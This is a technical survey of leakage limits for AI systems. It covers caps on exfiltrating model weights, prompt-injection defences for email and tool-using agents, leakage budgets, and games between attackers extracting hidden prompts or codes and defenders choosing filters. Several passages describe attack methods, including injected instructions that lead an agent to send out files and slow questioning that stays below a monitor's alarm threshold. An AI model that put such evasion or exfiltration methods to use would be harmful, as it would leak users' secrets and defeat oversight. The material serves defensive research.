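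Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* why a cap on outgoing data suits model weights in particular. The file is huge, so a thief must either move it fast and risk discovery, or move it slowly and end up with a model that may be out of date. But the cap must also allow for the model's answers, which can amount to hundreds of gigabytes a day for a large service. If legitimate answers total one terabyte a day, an intruder who controls the server producing them could send out a terabyte of weights in about a day without exceeding the cap.

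The company can tighten the limit by rerunning a random sample of answers on a separate, trusted computer and checking that they match. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this would stretch that one day to more than 200. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that reducing the leak to a few hundredths of a bit per token could slow the theft of weights enough to matter but would not protect small secrets.

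The arithmetic is stark. The table assumes a leak of 0.03 bits per token from a service that writes a trillion tokens a day.

| Secret | Size | Tokens needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹² bits | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 267 days |
| A hidden prompt | 1,000 bits | 33,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| A cryptographic key | 256 bits | 8,533 | Under 1 millisecond |

The weights are about 31 billion times larger than the key, so under any cap they would take about 31 billion times as long to leak. A cap strict enough to hold back the weights for a century would delay the key by a tenth of a second. To delay the key by 1,000 days, the company would have to limit the leak to about a quarter of a bit per day, when a single conversation can run to 8,533 tokens. Small secrets therefore need different protection, such as keeping them off any machine that communicates with the outside.

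Even for weights, the file's size can overstate the protection, because a thief might settle for a less precise copy. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file's size, and the time needed to send it out, by three quarters. The calculation also covers only the channel where outgoing data is counted. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody carries off a disk or uses a side channel. A competitor can also train a model on the service's ordinary answers, as in distillation, without obtaining the weights.

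### Agents that read text from strangers

Capacity limits can also apply inside a system. An AI agent that handles someone's email will eventually read a message in which an attacker has planted instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent may then follow them using the user's permissions, for example by sending out private files.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a way to divide work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model with no tools. The quarantined model's output must satisfy strict constraints, or the privileged model must handle it without reading it. For example, the quarantined model can find an address in an email and store it as VAR, and the privileged model can then send a message to VAR without reading the address.

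When the planner handles a value by name, it sees none of the value's contents. The value can still be unsafe, because if the attacker wrote the email, VAR may hold the attacker's address. Strict separation also works poorly for some jobs. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives the example of software engineering, where an agent has to keep reading feedback and revising its plan.

As a compromise, the quarantined model can choose its answer from a short list. The answer carries at most the base-2 logarithm of the list's length in bits, which is 1 bit for a yes or no and 3 bits for one of eight meeting times. By comparison, 100 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 1,661 bits. Every outcome that the other side can observe counts toward the list's length. If the quarantined model can also fail to reply, a yes/no question has three outcomes and carries up to 1.58 bits.

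These limits restrict both how much information an attacker's text can pass to the planner and how much of a private file can leak through the answer. They don't limit how much damage those bits can do. Although one bit is too small to carry a new set of instructions, it is enough to answer "should I pay this invoice?" The designer therefore has to make sure that every option on the list would be tolerable if an attacker had picked it.

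### Keeping a running account

By answering 256 yes/no questions, a component could pass on an entire 256-bit key. A ledger can limit this by adding up the maximum number of bits that each restricted answer could carry. With a limit of 20 bits, an agent could ask six questions with eight options each (18 bits), and the ledger would block the seventh.

If an agent got a new budget for each agent it started, it could get around its leakage limit by starting more agents. A leakage ledger therefore needs the rule described in *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), where a parent agent lends its helpers part of its own budget. The paper proves that within one round of loans, the whole group can't spend more than the first agent's budget.

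*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills over time. Each outgoing message reduces the allowance by an estimate of how much hidden data it might contain. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or blocks suspicious messages. Suppose an allowance holds 64 bits and regains 8 bits an hour. If the estimates are right, a destination can receive at most 64 + 8t hidden bits in t hours. A 256-bit key then takes at least a day to send, and a terabyte of model weights takes over 100 million years. However, someone who controls four destinations can get the whole key at once by receiving 64 bits at each.

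The charges in Metere's ledger may be wrong. An answer from a short list can carry only a known maximum amount of information, but the ledger has to estimate how much a free-form message carries, and any leak the estimate misses goes uncharged. With every defence active, Metere measured no remaining leakage through text. In the default mode, where some defences only raise alerts, leakage fell by 60% on average. Metere, who works for the company behind the software, tested it only against hiding methods built for the paper. Metere also concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

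Whether a budget protects the user can also depend on the order of the agent's steps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that may send one message. If the agent reads an untrusted email before sending its proper reply, injected instructions can use up the budget first. If it sends the reply first, no budget remains when it reads the email, and the ledger denies every injected request. A user who approves a tool for a single use faces the same risk, because injected instructions may use it first.

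### What a budget costs in practice

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tests a ledger that enforces a budget on how much an answer can depend on private documents. A small model on the user's side reads the documents, and a larger cloud model helps write the answer. The researchers planted a six-digit code in the documents and asked for it in 48 questions. Without a budget, the combined system printed the code 46 times. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, one version of the system never printed it.

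A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, so a budget of 16 nats is enough to reveal it completely, and the paper acknowledges that its guarantee is then empty. With a budget of 4 nats of mutual information, Fano's inequality limits an attacker's chance of learning the code to 34%. A limit of 4 nats on min-capacity would be far stronger, capping the chance of guessing the code at about 55 in a million.

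Keeping answers useful requires a larger budget. The median answer used 10 nats, and two-thirds of answers used no more than 16, so a 16-nat budget hardly affected quality for honest users. But that budget is too large to guarantee the safety of a six-digit code. The code stayed hidden in all 48 tests, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

*MNC* (2026) tests cumulative budgets on agents that exchange messages based on private information. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers loosened the budget, which they measure on their own scale.

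| Budget | Tasks completed | Leakage to the strongest attacker | Agent declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tightest | 42.1% | 0.012 | 24.6% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.035 | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 0.048 | 5.2% |

Raising the budget from its tightest setting to 0.5 increased task success by almost 13 percentage points, and doubling it to 1.0 added only 2 more. At 2.0, leakage rose to 0.062 with no further gain in task success, so that budget is a bad choice.

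On a set of tasks that require private evidence, agents that shared everything completed 86.5% of tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. One version of MNC's filter cut exposure to 2.9% but also lowered task success to 64.1%. When the agents could pass the hardest cases to a trusted intermediary, success recovered to 80.4% and exposure fell to 1.6%. But the intermediary had to handle 42% of the cases, so its availability accounted for much of the improvement.

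### Labels that permit or forbid

Most work on securing agents uses information-flow labels instead of counting bits. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces these labels back to computer security research of the 1970s. Each piece of data has a label that states who may read it, or whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything the agent derives from several pieces inherits all their restrictions. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, a summary of both may go only to Bob. If one source is untrusted, so is the result, and the agent may not take sensitive actions based on it.

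A rule based on labels treats one bit and a whole file alike. This makes the rule easy to enforce and, where it forbids a flow entirely, stronger than any budget above zero. It also makes the rule hard to use in practice, because once an agent has read one untrusted web page, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. *GIF* (2026) argues that a ban on all influence is too strict for language models, because any token may slightly affect every later one. It proposes measuring how much an input influences an output and intervening only when that influence is large.

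FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), combines the two approaches. If data returned by a tool would tighten the label on the agent's conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable the agent can't see. Otherwise, the data stays visible. The agent can learn about a hidden variable through constrained decoding, which forces a model's output into a fixed format. A format with few possible outputs has a small capacity, so the designer can justify relaxing the label for it.

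Labels also need exceptions, because a useful assistant has to share some information with outsiders. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which leaves these exceptions to a checker that an attacker can't talk to. The agent may read private records and write anything, but a separate program intercepts every outgoing message. If the recipient isn't allowed to see the records, a second model compares the message with them and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, because giving reasons could reveal what the records contain.

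With FlowSeal, the agent leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items across eight attacks. In one attack, an outsider invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and FlowSeal cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% under the best rival defence, which relied on instructions to the agent. Shim and colleagues also prove that no message derived from a private record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker makes a mistake, so the remaining quantity to measure is the checker's error rate.

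The checker's verdict is also an output that can depend on the private records, so an outsider who sees whether a message arrives may learn up to one bit each time. FlowSeal's labels don't track the total. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection and traffic analysis from their threat model, so an agent with FlowSeal would still need padding to hide its conversations from someone watching the network.

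## Attack and defence as a game over leakage

A company choosing a defence has to guess how attackers will respond, and attackers choose their questions to suit the defence. The success rates Fairoze and colleagues measured when extracting hidden four-digit numbers give a small example.

| | Adaptive prompts | Fixed prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 44% |

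The attacker does better with adaptive attacks against Opus and with fixed prompts against Gemini. A company that expected adaptive attacks would choose Gemini, where they succeed 23% of the time, but an attacker who foresaw this would use fixed prompts and succeed 44% of the time. Neither side can then do better by changing its choice alone, so this pair of choices is an equilibrium. In many games no pair of definite choices is stable, and each side has to choose at random to avoid being predictable.

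*Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) models attack and defence as a game with leakage as the payoff. The defender chooses from a finite list of defences and the attacker from a finite list of attacks, such as questions. Each pair of a defence d and an attack a determines a channel C_da from the secret to the output. Both sides know the lists, the channels and the prior. The payoff is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output, or any other gain that g-leakage allows. The game is zero-sum because the attacker tries to maximise this payoff and the defender tries to minimise it.

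### Information does not average like money

Suppose filter A makes a chatbot print its secret bit and filter B makes it print the opposite. If the company always uses the same filter, an attacker who knows which filter it is can work out the bit. If the company tosses a fair coin to choose the filter and hides the result, both outputs are equally likely whatever the secret is, and the attacker learns nothing about it. If the attacker sees the result, they learn the bit every time.

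Ordinary game theory values a random choice at the average of its options. This works for money. Someone who wins one of two chests at random, one holding 100 gold coins and the other 200, expects 150 coins whether or not they know which chest they won. Averaging can fail for leakage, because a coin toss between two filters that each reveal the bit with certainty is itself certain to reveal it only if the attacker sees the toss.

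For a hidden choice that uses defence i with probability μᵢ, the general rule is

V′(Σ μᵢCᵢ) ≤ Σ μᵢV′(Cᵢ)

where V′ is the attacker's chance of guessing correctly after seeing the output. The left-hand side is the payoff when the choice is hidden, and the right-hand side is the payoff when it is visible. An attacker who sees the choice can always ignore it, so hiding it never helps them. Mathematicians call a function with this property convex.

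Convexity breaks a standard axiom of game theory, which says that mixing two options with the same third option can't reverse a preference between them. An attacker prefers a filter that always prints the truth to one that prints it 90% of the time. But if the defender secretly uses a filter that always prints the opposite half the time, the attacker has a 50% chance of guessing correctly when the other filter is the truthful one and a 55% chance when it is the 90% one.

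In the original version of these games, the defender knows which program ran and can still read the answer. The hidden coin works like a cipher key. A chatbot's customers don't have that key, so the even mixture hides the secret bit from them as well as from the attacker. The method therefore helps a company only when the filters scramble something its customers don't need.

*Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the paper, also uses the ε of differential privacy as the payoff. Since ε measures the worst case, a visible random choice between two defences is generally as bad as the worse of them, but a hidden choice can still be better than either.

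### Why an equilibrium exists

The attacker always knows their own choice, so the payoff is an average weighted by the attacker's probabilities. It is also convex in the defender's probabilities. It therefore meets the conditions of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium when the attacker and defender each have finitely many choices.

To find the defender's side of it, suppose the defender has settled on probabilities δ(d) and the attacker knows them. The attacker's best reply is the single attack with the highest payoff. The defender therefore has to choose the probabilities that minimise

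max over a of V′(Σ δ(d)C_da)

Alvim and colleagues start with equal probabilities and repeatedly adjust them to weaken whichever attack is strongest. After each adjustment, they replace the numbers with the nearest valid set of probabilities. The final probabilities protect the defender even if the attacker knows them, as long as the outcome of each draw stays secret.

One experiment simulated a network of 30 phones that pass messages among themselves to hide who sent them. The attacker adds a corrupt phone at one of nine places, and the defender adds an honest one. A blind guess at the sender is right 3.3% of the time. If the defender always uses the best fixed place for the honest phone, the attacker can guess correctly 9.32% of the time. Choosing the place at random, with the probabilities the algorithm found, lowers this to 8.76%.

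The published payoffs show that this mix is not the best one. If the defender uses location 1 in 46% of cases and location 7 in the other 54%, the average payoff is at most 8.52% for every attack, and hiding the choice can't raise it. The algorithm had probably not converged.

### Two filters and two questions

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018) solve a small game that is easy to adapt to a chatbot. The secret is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the attacker can ask one of two questions.

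- Filter A always answers "no" to question 1 and states the secret in reply to question 2.
- Filter B states the opposite of the secret in reply to question 1. To question 2 it gives the opposite two-thirds of the time and the truth one-third of the time.

The table shows the attacker's chance of guessing the secret when they know the filter.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A | 50% | 100% |
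| Filter B | 100% | 67% |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the company always uses A, the attacker asks question 2, so the company would rather use B, and then the attacker would rather ask question 1.

Let p be the probability that the company uses A. Suppose the attacker has to ask before knowing the filter but finds out which one it was when the answer arrives. Their chance is then 1 − p/2 with question 1 and 2/3 + p/3 with question 2. The company minimises the larger of these by making them equal, which gives p = 2/5 and a chance of 4/5.

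Now suppose the attacker never finds out. With question 1, both filters answer "no" if the secret is "yes". If the secret is "no", the answer is "yes" with probability 1 − p. An attacker who guesses the opposite of the answer is right with probability 1 − p/2, so hiding the filter makes no difference here. With question 2, the answer matches the secret with probability p + (1 − p)/3 = 1/3 + 2p/3. As long as p is above 1/4, this is at least 1/2 and the attacker should believe the answer. The two chances are equal when

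1 − p/2 = 1/3 + 2p/3

so p = 4/7, and the attacker is right 5/7 of the time.

The attacker also has to randomise. If they ask question 1 with probability q, their overall chance is q(1 − p/2) + (1 − q)(1/3 + 2p/3). At q = 4/7 the terms in p cancel, so the chance is 5/7 for any p above 1/4. A smaller p only helps the attacker. The attacker can therefore guarantee 5/7, and the company can hold them to that.

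### Who moves first and who sees what

The same filters and questions give very different results under different rules.

| What each side knows | Attacker guesses correctly |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker sees the filter before asking | 100% |
| Neither sees the other's choice in advance; the attacker learns the filter with the answer | 80% |
| Neither sees the other's choice in advance; the filter stays hidden | 71% |
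| The company sees the question before choosing; the attacker learns the filter with the answer | 67% |
| The company sees the question before choosing; the filter stays hidden | 50% |

In the last row, the company defeats the attack completely. It always uses A for question 1, so the answer is "no" whatever the secret is. For question 2, it uses A a quarter of the time, so the answer matches the secret exactly half the time.

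Alvim and colleagues prove that moving second never hurts either side and that hiding the filter never hurts the defender. Whether the defender gains more from hiding the filter or from seeing the question depends on the game. In this game, seeing the question is slightly better, holding the attacker to 67% rather than 71%. If filter B always answered both questions with the opposite of the secret, seeing the question would not help against an attacker who learns the filter, because question 2 would always reveal the secret. Hiding the filter would still hold the attacker to 67%.

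A chatbot's operator has the advantage of reading each question before answering it. To use this advantage, the operator has to know how each filter's answer would depend on the secret. That is feasible for two fixed questions, but not for every question a user might type.

### Choosing a filter or model at random

Suppose a service picks filter A or B at the start of each session and keeps it until the end. An attacker can first ask a question whose answer they already know. If only one filter distorts that answer, the reply reveals which filter is in use, and the attacker can then ask whichever question works against it. In the game above, this raises their chance from 71% to 100%. The first reply alone contains no information about the secret, like the stored coin toss in the earlier section on adaptive attackers.

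Even without a test question, an attacker may be able to tell which filter is in use. Alvim and colleagues point out that two programs can have different running times, and that the choice between them can stay hidden only if both have the same set of possible outputs. Language models differ in speed and writing style, so a service that switches between Opus and Gemini would struggle to hide which one is answering.

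Drawing a new filter for every answer defeats the test question, but it lets the attacker learn more by repeating a question. At the equilibrium of p = 4/7, a single "yes" to question 1 proves that the secret is "no". An attacker who asks it ten times and never sees a "yes" can be almost sure that the secret is "yes". This strategy is right 99.8% of the time, although the equilibrium limits the attacker to 71% for one question. Repeating a question doesn't help against the rule in the last row of the table, because every answer is independent of the secret. A service that answers many questions therefore needs a defence designed for all of them together.

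A password checker shows the same weakness. If it compares a guess with the password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch, its running time reveals how many bits matched before that. Alvim and colleagues analysed 3-bit passwords with an uneven prior, under which a blind guess was right 44% of the time. With any fixed order of checking, one well-chosen attempt raised the attacker's chance of guessing the password to 93%. A hidden random order limited that chance to 66% without increasing the average running time. Always checking every bit takes longer and still gives the attacker a 66% chance, because the attacker learns whether the guess was right.

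With a random order, however, an attacker can submit the same wrong guess many times and use the average running time to work out how many of its bits are wrong. They can then change one bit and see whether that number rises or falls. After doing this for each bit, they know the whole password, unless the checker limits the number of attempts.

### Games with many rounds

The 2017 and 2018 papers leave repeated observations to future work. Research on repeated games covers parts of the problem, mostly with payoffs other than leakage.

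*A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2020) studies a defender who disguises how the computers on a network are configured. Its privacy guarantee holds for one round, but an attacker with unlimited rounds may discover the real configurations. The paper therefore derives a maximum number of rounds, which serves as a leakage budget for those configurations.

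Repeated random choices also need a supply of randomness that the opponent can't observe. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2019) examines zero-sum games in which this supply leaks. Earlier work had found what a player can guarantee in the long run, and the paper studies how quickly the value of a finite game approaches that guarantee as the number of rounds grows. A predictable random number generator would gradually reveal a chatbot's hidden choices.

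Responding only to the last attack can also be a mistake. In simulations for *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018), a defender moved resources to the parts of a network that the attacker had reached in the previous round. This left other parts weaker, and the attacker exploited them. A company that retrains its filter after each successful attack runs a similar risk if the new filter is worse than the old one at catching earlier attacks.

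*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models an intruder who scouts a network before each advance. The intruder may learn the defender's latest move exactly, hold a probabilistic belief about it, or learn nothing. The model treats exact knowledge as a failure of operational security, perhaps through an insider. Alvim and colleagues' visible and hidden choices are the two ends of this range.

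Another approach is to change how the system stores the secret, so that leaks from different rounds are harder to combine. *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (2026) analyses a secret that two parties hold as separate shares and re-randomise in every round. The attacker may extract a limited amount of information from each party per round and can use earlier answers to decide what to extract next. This way of storing a secret could suit a cryptographic key, but it is much harder to apply to hidden instructions because the model has to read them in full to follow them.

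Long games also make leakage harder to score. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* explains that the usual definition, applied to a single observed output, uses the attacker's belief both to choose the guess and to judge it. If an early answer misleads an attacker into being 90% sure of the wrong value, the definition scores that wrong guess as 90% successful. The paper separates the two roles.

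### Alarms and costs

A monitor changes the game by making some questions dangerous to ask. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, the 2025 analysis of company assistants introduced earlier, gives the attacker the objective

I(S; O₁, …, O_T) − λ × Σ over t of Pr(alarm at question t)

where S is the secret, O₁ to O_T are the answers, and λ is how much the attacker minds an alarm. If λ is large, the attacker avoids any question that is likely to raise one, which is how a monitor comes to limit capacity.

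Lower capacity alone doesn't stop a patient attacker. Suppose the secret is a nine-digit code, which contains about 30 bits, and the first alarm ends the attacker's access. Direct questions reveal 3 bits each and raise an alarm 20% of the time, while indirect ones reveal half a bit and raise an alarm 1% of the time. Extracting the code takes ten direct questions, which raise no alarm with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. It takes sixty indirect questions, but they raise no alarm with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so the slow attack is about five times as likely to succeed.

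The company could make the monitor more sensitive, but to cut the slow attack's chance of going unnoticed to 11%, the monitor would have to raise an alarm on 3.7% of indirect questions. An honest employee who asked 60 similar questions would then trigger an alarm 89% of the time. A limit of 20 questions works better, because the attacker would need at least eight direct questions to get all 30 bits. The chance of going unnoticed falls to 15% without any extra false alarms, but the limit also restricts honest employees who need more than 20 questions.

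The paper tests its detector only on conversations that the researchers made up. With false alarms on 10% of harmless conversations, the detector caught 90% of attacks, compared with 60% for a simpler rule based on keywords and refusals. At 5% false alarms, the figures were 75% and 40%. The introduction claims 96% detection at 5% false alarms, which contradicts the paper's results table.

The paper's graph of leakage over successive questions is illustrative, not measured. It shows an unprotected secret fully revealed after about nine questions, while a system with differential privacy leaks about half of its secret after ten. According to the text, the slower leak fits a rate of about 0.05 bits per question. At that rate, ten questions reveal half of a one-bit secret but less than 2% of a nine-digit code.

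The paper promises to compare a fast attack with a slow one that stays below the detection threshold, but the section for this comparison is missing, so the paper never measures how much the detector reduces leakage. The researchers also simulated cutting off access to internal documents once the detector's suspicion score was high enough. They report that this drastically reduced successful attacks, with some false alarms, but give no figures. An attacker can see when the assistant loses access, so someone with several accounts could use the cut-offs to learn what triggers the detector.

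Alvim and colleagues leave costs out of their games, because with costs one side's loss no longer equals the other's gain. Costs can help the defender. Suppose a correct guess in the game with two filters is worth $1,000 to the attacker. A blind guess is worth $500 on average, and seeing one answer from the hidden mix raises that to $714. If the attacker expects to lose more than $214 by asking, perhaps because the company would close a valuable account, the attack isn't worth making. The company could then choose the filters that inconvenience its customers least while keeping the attacker's expected gain below that cost.
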